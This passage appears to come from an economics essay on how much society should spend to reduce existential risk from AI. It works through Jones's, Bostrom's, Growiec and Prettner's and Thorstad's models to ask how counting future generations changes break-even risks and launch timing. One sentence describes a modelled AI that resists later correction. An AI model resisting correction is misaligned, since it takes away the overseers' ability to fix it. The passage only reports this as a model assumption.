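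On the other hand, the baseline may be much too pessimistic about what the first few billion dollars would achieve. With US GDP at about $31 trillion, it implies that lowering a 1% risk by 0.01 percentage points costs roughly $900 billion. Shulman and Thornley's programme against three catastrophes is supposed to achieve the same for $40 billion, and the highest estimate in the *Thresholds* model was $1.25 billion. Those figures are guesses too, but the baseline's curve was chosen to describe spending on the scale of a year's GDP, so it is a poor guide to what a few good research groups could do.

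This affects Jones's more modest recent claim, in his 2026 slides, that spending a third of one per cent of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. On his own curve, counting all ten years of spending, the benefit to people alive today justifies that budget only if the risk is above about 2.4%. If the first $100 billion is several times more effective than the curve implies, the necessary risk is correspondingly lower. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right amount but it was far above current spending.

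The risk function also assumes that spending never raises the risk, since δ(x) can only fall. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. If a programme raises the risk on average, no horizon can justify it, and counting more people makes it look worse.

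Others doubt that money is the main cost. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that its economic value is too high for anyone to do so. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* whether investment in safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. If they do, the cost includes any delayed benefits of AI, which x leaves out.

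### What a life is worth when everyone dies

Judith Chevalier, an economist who discussed the paper at the same conference, accepts that society should invest heavily in reducing AI risk but questions the $10 million value. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that people reveal this value when they pay for safer cars and aircraft, where accidents kill a few people and the buyer gets most of the protection. Extinction would kill everyone, and most of the protection from reducing its risk would go to people other than the buyer.

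Chevalier compares AI with asteroids. NASA changed an asteroid's path in 2022, and she estimates, on generous assumptions, that the whole American effort cost about $3 billion and halved the danger. By her figures, this lowered the ten-year probability of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, the government paid about $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. Using $750,000 instead would raise every threshold in the table tenfold. With all ten years charged, the break-even probability would be about 24% for people alive today and 8% with the added generation.

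But the asteroid figure is weak evidence that Americans value lives so little. It shows what the government paid, and a government that can halve a danger for $3 billion has no reason to pay more, however much the result is worth. To turn this price into a value, Chevalier has to assume that further spending would have worked equally well. She also includes asteroids that could destroy only one city in her probability, and counts each as if it would kill the whole country. Without them, the same $3 billion comes to about $1.2 million per life. She herself suggests that the public may care a lot about extinction but find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

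Her other objection is that a country that lowers the risk of extinction protects everyone, so other countries can benefit without contributing, and some might even develop AI faster while the careful ones hold back. In the forum post, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) reads Jones as deliberately counting only American lives over the next 20 years, to match ordinary government analysis. On that reading, the added generation should also be American.

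Lashkari asks whether human extinction is simply the sum of everyone's deaths. In Jones's formula it is, both for the living and for the added generation. A further loss, such as the end of a shared human project, would have to enter the model as a separate amount.

### A risk nobody can measure

Lashkari also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimates. He lists possible biases, including overconfidence and the wording of the questions, and quotes critics who think the best-known survey reflects the standpoint of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and similar authors assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans and don't examine its incentives. Both objections are reasons to expect a lower risk (δ₀), but they don't change the thresholds.

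Jones uses a single best estimate of the unknown probability. Lashkari suggests planning for the highest plausible value as an alternative. If the plausible range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the planner acts as if the risk were 5%. That is above every threshold in the table, so the planner spends something whether or not future generations count, and the number of generations counted affects only the amount.

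Jones also assumes that society chooses its budget only once. Lashkari would let it choose repeatedly as it learns how dangerous AI is. A small early budget could then be worth paying partly for the information it brings, which would favour some spending even below the break-even probability, with or without the added generation.

### Later models

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, replaces the assumed risk function with an account of how safety improves. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later danger, so the same amount of it does more good if done earlier. A regulator looks for the split that most lowers the probability of catastrophe while limiting the loss of services to customers and the delay to new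 models.

In Gan's main case, customers give up about two months' worth of services from the period in which AI advances to its peak. This lowers a 25% probability of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% probability to 51%. The sacrifice is far smaller than in Jones's baseline, where spending a year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they do not establish how effective spending is. But they show that estimates depend heavily on whether safety takes resources from one company's computing power or from everything a country consumes.

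Gan doesn't put a value on lives, so N_F has no role in the model. To get a break-even probability from it, one would have to price the lost services and compare them with the lives saved. Then m would enter exactly as it does in Jones's condition.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future in which AI brings both abundance and a risk of extinction with one in which abundance is certain but people give up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, to guarantee it. They find that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption each year. That sacrifice removes all the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline no amount of spending removes more than half of it, which is one reason the two results can't be compared directly.

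## When the added generations would also benefit from AI

On the total view, counting more people strengthens the case for any programme that makes a catastrophe less likely. Building advanced AI is different because, if it succeeds, it could bring cures, higher incomes and longer lives to the same people whom a catastrophe would kill or prevent from being born. The break-even risk is the most risk those benefits are worth. Adding a century of births can lower it several-fold, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending mainly on what happens if nobody builds AI now.

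### If AI could come later

Suppose we can launch advanced AI today or wait ten years for a safer version. The early launch gives living people a gain G but carries an extra risk of extinction. If it succeeds, they have a future worth S in total, and that is what extinction would take from them. They should accept the early launch if

extra risk < G ÷ S

Someone born in year 40 has AI from birth whether it starts early or late, so she gains almost nothing from an early start. A catastrophe would still take her whole life. Adding people like her multiplies the loss S by m and leaves the gain G nearly unchanged, so the acceptable extra risk becomes G ÷ (m × S), the old figure divided by m.

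For example, say living people would have 60 more years on average if AI came today and 57 if it came in ten years, because some would die while they waited. The early start is worth 3 years in 60, so they should accept an extra risk of up to 5%. Now add 1.5 births per living person, as in the UN's medium projection for the next century, and assume that each of these people would live to 150 with AI. Even those born during the wait would still be children when it ended. Extinction now destroys 60 + 1.5 × 150 = 285 years per living person, the gain is still 3 years, and the acceptable extra risk falls to about 1.1%. (Here m is 4.75, higher than before, because AI lengthens the later lives so much.)

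### If it is now or never

Keep the same numbers, but suppose that turning AI down today means never having it. Living people would then have 45 more years instead of 60, and people born later would live to 75 instead of 150. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI)

If we count only people now alive, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 45/60, or 25%. With the added people, the total is 157.5 years without AI and 285 with it, so the limit rises to about 45%. This is because AI doubles the length of later lives but extends the remaining lives of people now alive by only a third. If later lives also grew by a third, from 75 years to 100, the limit would stay at 25% however many people we added.

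One formula covers both cases. Let g be the share of living people's future that they owe to launching now, and h the same share for the added people:

acceptable risk = (g + (m − 1) × h) ÷ m

This is an average of g and h, weighted by how much each group has at stake. If AI would arrive later without today's launch, h is close to zero and the result is g ÷ m. If AI would never arrive without today's launch, h may be as large as g or larger. The cases therefore differ in whether they assume the added people would get AI's benefits without today's launch.

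Whether turning AI down means "never" also depends on the horizon. Suppose turning it down today postponed it by 200 years. Almost nobody counted in a 100-year horizon would live to see AI, since even someone born in year 100 would have to reach the age of 100. With a 200-year horizon, many people would live to see it, mostly those born after about year 125, and for them the decision would be closer to a delay.

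Real decisions can mix the two. Bostrom lists ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, including a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of a permanent ban raises the acceptable extra risk from 5% to 7% when only living people are counted, and from 1.1% to 5.4% when the century of births is included. If the chance is above one in six, counting the added people strengthens the case for an early launch instead of weakening it. People who want a pause for the sake of later generations therefore have good reason to care whether it would end.

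### Higher incomes

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In its simplest model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption, so another year of AI brings a 10% gain in consumption and an expected loss equivalent to 6%. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

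How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls with the square of consumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they shouldn't use AI at all under either assumption.

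Jones counts everyone, present and future, but population cancels out of this model because every person gets the same growth and faces the same loss. Adding a century of births therefore wouldn't change the break-even estimate. This is the now-or-never case with h equal to g, and it depends on the simplifying assumption that all the growth happens at once and that there is none without AI.

Jones drops this simplification in a second model. Incomes grow at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and the risk of extinction comes once, at the start. With the steeper fall in the value of a dollar, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Jones again counts all future people, but he discounts the future, and the discount rate and birth rate affect his result only through their difference, which he sets at 1%. A calculation that ignored births and discounted at 1% would give the same 4.9%, so the figure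 doesn't show how much counting future people changes the result.

Jones doesn't run the case with no discounting and 1.5 added births per living person, spread evenly over a century, but his other numbers are enough to work it out. The acceptable risk falls from 3.5% for living people alone to 2.6% with the added births, because ordinary growth would make people more than seven times richer in a century anyway, and by then extra income adds little to their wellbeing. Later generations would be rich by today's standards, and Jones makes a similar point about people alive now, that the poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on AI.

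*The Economics of p(doom)* applies a similar comparison to a future in which AI takes over all important decisions. Incomes then grow by perhaps 30% a year if the AI's goals match ours, but everyone dies at once if they don't. Without a takeover, growth continues at 1.75% a year. Growiec and Prettner discount an endless future and leave population size out of their formula, though they explain that steady population growth would have the same effect as a lower discount rate.

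With a 3% discount rate and their preferred assumption about risk aversion, the highest acceptable risk of a fatal takeover is 0.28% (the text misprints it as 0.0028%). With logarithmic utility, it is 45%. Lowering the discount rate to 0.2%, which gives later people more weight, reduces the first figure to 0.08% and raises the second to 88%. The figures move in opposite directions because the preferred assumption puts an upper limit on wellbeing, which later generations would come close to through ordinary growth. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so people born late in the century gain enormously from decades of 30% growth. Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* that, without a limit, an economy that grew to infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

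Adding only a century of births has a milder effect. Suppose living people have 45 years left on average, people born later live 74, and nobody's years are discounted. With Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, the acceptable risk then falls from 0.27% to 0.21% under their preferred assumption and rises from 52% to 70% with logarithmic utility. Their paper contains neither calculation.

I would not put much weight on the 0.28%. I worked backwards from the tables in *The Economics of p(doom)* and found that current consumption must be about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which puts people today at 99.5% of the highest wellbeing they could ever reach. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper. With Jones's value, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16%. The choice of value for a year of life therefore changes the result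 far more than adding a century of births does.

The paper also considers an AI that starts out well aligned but resists later correction, which delays extinction. At a 3% discount rate, a planner with the preferred risk aversion would accept certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. Almost nobody alive today will be alive in 110 years, so an estimate that counts only living people would include practically no loss from extinction in that year. A 100-year horizon would include billions of the people who would die then, but it would leave out nearly all the victims if extinction came after 200 years.

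### Longer lives

Growth of 10% a year would probably come with better medicine. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk in the second model rises from 4.9% to 29%. The increase is large because extra years of life, unlike extra income, don't lose value as people get richer. Someone who will probably die of cancer or heart disease can reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI if AI would cure both.

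Jones then gives the future more weight in a version where AI immediately brings infinite consumption. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical gains, but rises from 30% to 91% with them. This surprising rise comes partly from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while deaths fall, which makes the population in the world with AI grow permanently faster.

His next example removes this effect. The same number of people are born every year, AI doubles how long they live, and nobody discounts the future. Society should accept a risk of up to 50%, since an even chance of double the life-years or none has the same expected value as leaving things alone. Adding a century of births is much more like this example than the one that gives 91%. In the undiscounted version of his second model, with 10% growth and half the death rate, the limit is 52% for living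 people and 51% with the added births. Counting the added people barely changes the limit because they have about as much to gain, relative to what they could lose, as living people do.

Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without it, people alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If the choice is between launching it immediately and never launching it, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. He leaves future generations for later work.

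Counting those generations barely changes the 97% limit. A person born later would live about 73 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so with 1.5 births per living person the limit is about 96%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall from 33% to 25%, because 20 years is a smaller proportional gain for a newborn than for someone with 40 years left. Both calculations assume that AI doesn't change the number of births, which is doubtful if people live for 1,400 years.

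### How long to wait

Bostrom does not think the choice is now or never, and most of his paper is about how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In this delay case, counting a century of births makes a large difference.

In the basic timing model, living people die at a rate d₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and d₁ of 0.07% after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe falls at a rate r. Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived for centuries. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

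(d₀ − d₁) ÷ (d₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk falls to 19%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far.

Now add n people who will be born over the century for each person alive today. If the wait is no longer than a few decades, almost all of them will be alive at the launch or born after it, so waiting makes the launch safer for them at hardly any cost. The condition, which is an extension of Bostrom's and not in his paper, becomes

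(d₀ − d₁) ÷ (d₀ + r + n × r × e^(d₀t))

where t is the length of the wait. The last term grows with t because fewer of today's people are left to benefit from hurrying. With n at 1.5, the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch is about 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the wait goes from eight months to nine and a half years. By comparison, the 3% discount rate that Bostrom tries in an appendix lengthens the first wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

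Slow safety research still strengthens the case for an early launch. If safety work removes 2% of the risk each year, waiting another year is worthwhile for living people only while the risk is above 54%. Counting the century of births lowers that threshold only to 32%. This matters for Bostrom's more detailed models, in which safety improves very quickly for a few months after researchers have a finished system to study and then slows down. He concludes that developers should finish the system quickly and then pause briefly. Adding a century of births would make the best pause longer, but much of the benefit would still come early in the pause.

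With enough added people, deaths during the wait would carry little weight, and the main reason to hurry would be that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder with this trade-off, in which the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly risk from other dangers.

The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each calculation. Only Bostrom's 97% appears in the papers. The other figures come from applying each paper's model, without discounting, to living people and then to 1.5 additional births per living person.

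| Calculation | Whom the paper counts | Living people | With a century of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, faster growth | Everyone, discounted | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate | Everyone, discounted | 52% | 51% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, preferred risk aversion | Endless future, discounted; population size left out | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, logarithmic utility | Endless future, discounted; population size left out | 52% | 70% |
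| Bostrom, now or never | People alive today | 97% | 96% |
| Bostrom, risk at launch after waiting, starting from 50% | People alive today | 19% | 6% |

### Replies on behalf of future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom counting only people alive today. He acknowledges that Bostrom is open about this and leaves the wider analysis for later, but he considers it too convenient, because Bostrom can answer critics who call the conclusions reckless by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly when the later work may come too late to matter.

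In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be one voice in a "moral parliament" and is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though leaving out future generations affects the two halves of his paper very differently. A reader who added a century of births could keep the 97% almost unchanged but would have to double the waiting time in the main example. The advice on timing, which is the more useful half for anyone making decisions about AI, therefore depends much more on whom we count.

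Bostrom writes that an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild with decades left to live, but the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent, so these concerns roughly cancel. This works for grandchildren who are already alive, but those not yet born don't risk dying during a ten-year wait. Concern for them is therefore a reason to wait, and no opposing concern on their side offsets it. Häggström makes the related complaint that if he cares about future generations, Bostrom's analysis leaves that preference out.

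Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That would protect living people from a gamble by a few executives on their behalf, but it would do less for the added people, who can't vote. A majority could choose an early launch to improve their own chances of a long life, even if most of the loss would fall on people born later.

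Defining a catastrophe is a further difficulty. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone would then affect life expectancy today as much as the certain death of 97% of people. Jones also treats the two risks as equivalent, but he adds that many people feel extinction is worse, which could lower the acceptable risk.

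If 3% of humanity survives for certain and has children at the usual rate, the average number of future births is the same as with a 3% chance that everyone survives and a 97% chance that no one does. Counting future births therefore makes the risk of extinction worse than the certain loss of 97% of humanity only if the survivors have unusually large families and the horizon is long enough for that to matter.

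## Reasons for stopping after one or two centuries, and objections

Under the total view, the reason to count a child born in year 99 applies equally to a child born in year 101, so ending a break-even estimate after one or two centuries needs a different justification. The usual justifications are based on whom people care about, how far ahead anyone can forecast, how long humanity will last and what voters will pay for.

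### Caring most about near descendants

Most people care more about their grandchildren than about people alive in 2400, and in the 1970s several philosophers built accounts of obligation on that fact. Martin Golding argued that we have obligations to members of our moral community, and that we know too little about what remote generations will value to be sure they belong to it. John Passmore described a chain of love, in which people care about the next generation or two and try to hand the world on in better condition. John Rawls asked how much each generation should save for later ones, and at first imagined the people choosing the rule as heads of families who care about their nearest descendants.

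The National Academy of Public Administration's *Deciding for the Future* (1997) turned a similar idea into advice for officials. The US Department of Energy, which had to clean up waste from making nuclear weapons, had asked how to divide money between present and future people. The Academy's panel answered that each generation's main obligation is to the living and the next generations. Each generation equips its successors to cope with the problems it leaves them, and they do the same for theirs.

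Affection fades gradually rather than stopping at a date. Someone who cares about each generation half as much as the one before still cares a little about every generation. A defender of a horizon of one or two centuries can reply that it is a convenient shorthand for fading concern. If every generation has the same number of births, weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2, which is the same as counting two generations, or about 60 years of births, at full weight. If concern falls by only a fifth per generation, the weights add up to 5, or about 150 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a defender who relies on it can no longer claim that everyone inside the horizon matters equally.

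A further problem is that family feeling gives a woman a special reason to care about her own grandchildren, but not about 12 billion strangers. Rawls himself denied that living later is in itself a reason to care less about someone. He later dropped the assumption about family feeling and asked for a savings rule that has no last generation and that each generation would want all earlier ones to have followed.

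Overlapping lives give a better argument for stopping at 100 years in particular. A baby born today might live to 100 and hold a baby born in that year, but hardly anyone born later will be alive at the same time as anyone living now. This makes a cutoff of one century less arbitrary, though it can't justify a cutoff of two centuries. It is also hard to see why the mere possibility of meeting someone should matter so much, since each of us will meet only a tiny fraction of the people born in the next century.

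### Forecasts that get worse with distance

The panel preferred near generations partly because long projections are less certain. Standard UN population projections stop at 2100 for much the same reason. The likely range for world population in 2300 is 2 billion to 26 billion.

However, not knowing how many people there will be is a poor reason to assume there will be none, which is certainly wrong unless humanity dies out. A cautious analyst could use a low projection instead. If the UN's low variant continued, 7.1 billion people would be born in the next century, 1.6 billion in the century after that and less than half a billion in all later centuries. The resulting estimate would be close to one that stops after 100 years, but it would still count everyone.

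Ignorance about how people will live is a more serious reason for stopping. If lives in year 150 were as likely to be terrible as to be good, preventing those births might be no loss on average. But few people are that uncertain, and nothing suggests that our ignorance begins suddenly in year 100. A National Academy of Public Administration panel treated our ignorance of what later generations will want as a reason to avoid closing off their options, and extinction closes off all of them.

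The panel also argued for discounting distant dangers because later generations are likely to correct them. This reasoning makes sense for a leaking waste tank but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to correct it.

### If humanity may not last

A programme that prevents extinction this decade doesn't guarantee that anyone will be born in year 150, because something else may kill everyone first. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a simple model, which comes from Toby Ord, to show how much this matters. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and in every century humanity has the same probability r of going extinct. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected value of the future:

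V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, V is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries' worth of value. At 50% it is one century, and at 0.1% it is 999. The 20% figure is close to several published estimates. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by then. The astronomer Martin Rees gives 50%, but his estimate is for the collapse of civilisation, which people could survive.

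The model doesn't quite support the conclusion that someone who believes in a 20% risk may stop counting after four centuries, or even two. If r is the risk per century, a programme that gets humanity safely through the present century saves that century and, on average, (1 − r)/r later ones, or 1/r centuries altogether. Counting the whole future, with each century weighted by its chance of happening, gives the same total as counting 1/r centuries in full. The table applies this to the $12 trillion programme that removes a tenth of the risk. It assumes that births level off, with 12.2 billion in the first century and 11 billion in each later one.

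| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected later centuries | Equivalent horizon at full weight | m by headcount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 years | 3.8 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 4 | 500 years | 7.8 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 years | 134 | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 years | 1,330 | 0.0007% |

A 200-year horizon thus matches a future in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying out each century. A 100-year horizon matches one in which humanity is certain to die out in the second century. Hardly anyone expects either future, so although the risk of extinction is a good reason not to count a million years, it is a weak reason to stop at 100 or 200.

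The model also implies that, if a programme lowers the risk in this century only, removing a given fraction of that risk is worth the same at any level of risk. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, so r cancels out and the benefit is f × v. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth a tenth of a century, and so is removing a tenth of a 2% risk, because the lower risk goes with a longer future. If the same risk applied to every century, there would be no break-even probability, because a programme that removes a tenth of the risk would be worth its cost either at every level of risk or at no level.

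Thorstad shows elsewhere how much risks from other sources can change a published estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie evaluated a $250 billion biosecurity programme, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years with a population of 10 billion. One of their three models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. If the total extinction risk is instead 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, about 400 times as much.

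### If the danger later passes

The model assumes that the risk never falls. Many people who think the present is very dangerous also expect that, if humanity survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there. Philosophers call this idea the time of perils.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then falls to a lower level. The benefit of removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

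f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign can never exceed f × v, so any large benefit must come from reaching safety. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, V_safe is 999 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (The article's text gives 160, which its own table assigns to a later risk of 0.01%.) With a constant 20% risk, the same reduction was worth a tenth of a century. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the benefit falls back to a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not reach safety whatever we do now.

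Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that richer societies value extra consumption less and spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists worry about dangers from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it.

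These objections are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but defending the horizon requires coming close to ruling that possibility out. If the risk has even a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0.1% after two centuries, and otherwise stays at 20%, surviving this century saves about 85 centuries on average. AI makes the possibility harder to rule out, since some people expect a successful AI transition to end the dangerous period. Thorstad leaves that argument aside because it raises too many questions for one article.

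### What voters will pay for

Even a democratic government that accepted that the far future matters enormously could not keep a policy based on that belief for long. Shulman and Thornley describe what such a policy might involve. The state might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for all this. Counting only the next one or two centuries limits how much people today could be asked to give up for future generations.

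A horizon is a strange way to set that limit, though, because voters accept or refuse costs, and a long horizon may require little spending if safety is cheap, while a short one can still require a lot. Voters might well reject the spending that Jones's model recommends with either 100 or 200 years of births. When the model is corrected to include the cost of all ten years of spending, a society that puts the risk at 1% should spend 6% of GDP a year on safety if it counts 100 years of births, and 9% to 11% if it counts 200.

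Someone who values a statistical life at $10 million would pay $1,000 to lower her own risk of dying by 0.01 percentage points. If m is 2.5, the same cut in extinction risk is worth another $1,500 to her for the sake of people not yet born. Perhaps she agrees, but that is a claim about her preferences, and an analyst could test it by asking her.

Shulman and Thornley propose roughly that. They would add to the ordinary cost-benefit test whatever citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. In their hypothetical example, Americans would give $5 a year each for projects that mainly help the distant future. The government could then spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again. Resources' *Time and Money* suggests a similar test for climate policy, a mock referendum that asks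 people what they would pay to reduce present and future risks together. This would avoid having to value benefits over very long periods, but the answers might depend on how the question was asked.

Democratic acceptability is a good reason for a government to limit what it spends on the future. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But democratic acceptability doesn't favour any particular birth year as the place to stop counting.

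### Precedents from nuclear waste

Governments managing nuclear waste have had to decide what they owe to people centuries from now. The Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Public Administration how to compare risks to the next two to four generations with risks to people 500 or 1,000 years from now. The academy's panel replied that nobody could make the comparison reliably, so officials should concentrate on present and near-future generations.

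The panel made an exception to this short horizon and said that officials should give extra weight to distant people when there is a plausible threat of irreversible or catastrophic harm. The panel's example was the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Chelyabinsk in Russia, which spread radioactive material over more than 1,000 square kilometres. The possibility of another such accident in the far future should count against storing liquid waste near the surface, even if that were much cheaper than burying it in solid form. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be irreversible, so the exception would cover it. The panel's simple ranking also puts dangers to both present and future people first, ahead of dangers to present people alone.

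According to *Equity in Waste Management Decisions*, by a participant in the project, managers at the department that paid for the report were not using it. Kadak (2000), who served on the panel, complained that agencies decide case by case and judge risks inconsistently, even within a single agency.

Sweden plans for far longer periods. The *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2004* (2004) describes a repository meant to keep spent fuel away from living things for hundreds of thousands of years. It holds that each generation should take care of its own waste, but that respect for people's autonomy extends to future generations, who may want to retrieve the fuel or use it. In *Final salutations*, Bråkenhielm (2019) gives the compromise adopted by KASAM, the council that advises the Swedish government on nuclear waste, which is that a repository should make inspection unnecessary but not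 impossible. On this approach, we still have obligations to people in the distant future, although distance in time affects what we owe them.

Neither country's policy has much bearing on people who would never be born. A leaking repository harms people who exist, and one can object to that without thinking that a missing birth is a loss. A closer precedent is the research group Rethink Priorities' model for comparing charitable causes, which counts no effects of existential-risk work after the year 3023. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* endorses this limit on the grounds that the effects of an intervention quickly fade. But the limit is a thousand years away, and whether the effect of preventing extinction fades within one or two centuries depends on the risks that follow.

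### The child born in year 101

The main objection to a finite horizon is that if a missing birth in year 99 is a loss, and birth dates do not matter morally, then a missing birth in year 101 is an equal loss, provided the life would have been equally good. The same reasoning extends to year 102, and eventually to every life there could ever be.

At each step of this argument, two lives count exactly the same, so it doesn't go wrong by adding up many small differences, as does the argument that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Alexandrie and Eden combine the two premises in what they call generalized totalism, the view that every additional good life adds the same amount of value whenever it is lived.

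Counting further ahead can lead to extreme conclusions. Bostrom described a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, or about 10 million billion lives. That would make m about 1.2 million, and the $12 trillion programme would break even if the risk of extinction were 1 in 125 million. Thorstad points out that humanity would have to be very safe to last that long. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires an extinction risk below about two in a million per century.

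On person-affecting views, a missing birth is not a loss. This avoids the objection, but it also means that the year-99 birth doesn't count. Only the people the catastrophe would kill count, so for an extinction in the near future m is close to 1 whatever the horizon. Lewis also mentions a milder view, on which creating happy people has some value but much less than making existing people happy. If a missing birth counts for even a tenth of a death, the objection still applies, since a tenth of 10 million billion lives is an enormous number.

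Arguing that birth dates matter is no easier. Economists commonly discount later benefits, but Parfit (1981) opposed this practice in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*. The National Academy of Public Administration also rejected it as a guide to the far future, because it can reduce the value of the Earth to almost nothing within a few hundred years. Even people who accept discounting have no reason to accept a cutoff. Discounting gives a child born on the last day of year 100 slightly more weight than one born the next morning, whereas a cutoff gives the older child full weight and the younger one none.

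One might also object that additional lives don't all add the same value, since on some views an extra person adds less when there are already many people. Alexandrie and Eden note a result by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas that weakens this objection. If our choices leave a large enough population unaffected, such as everyone who has already lived, many of these views recommend nearly the same choices as the total view.

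I think the best reply is to accept that year 101 counts and point out that the number of future births need not be vast. If births shrink by a fifth per generation after 2100 and the extinction risk is 20% per century, the expected number of future births is about 20 billion. Counting only the first 200 years of those births, at full weight, gives 18 billion. So m is 3.4 for the whole future and 3.2 for the 200-year horizon. Even with no further extinction risk, only about 24 billion more people would be born, and m would be 3.9.

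On those assumptions, stopping after two centuries leaves out very little, so it can be justified without claiming that later people don't matter. But this reply depends on fertility staying low. If births level off, m rises to 7.8 at the same extinction risk, and much higher if the risk later falls. The effect of the year-101 objection on a break-even estimate therefore depends partly on demographic forecasts.

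### A cutoff that moves forward every year

A horizon of "the next 100 years" also moves forward each year. An estimate made in 2026 counts births up to 2126, and one made in 2027 counts births up to 2127. A child born in 2127 therefore counts for nothing in the first estimate and for a full life in the second, although nothing about the child has changed.

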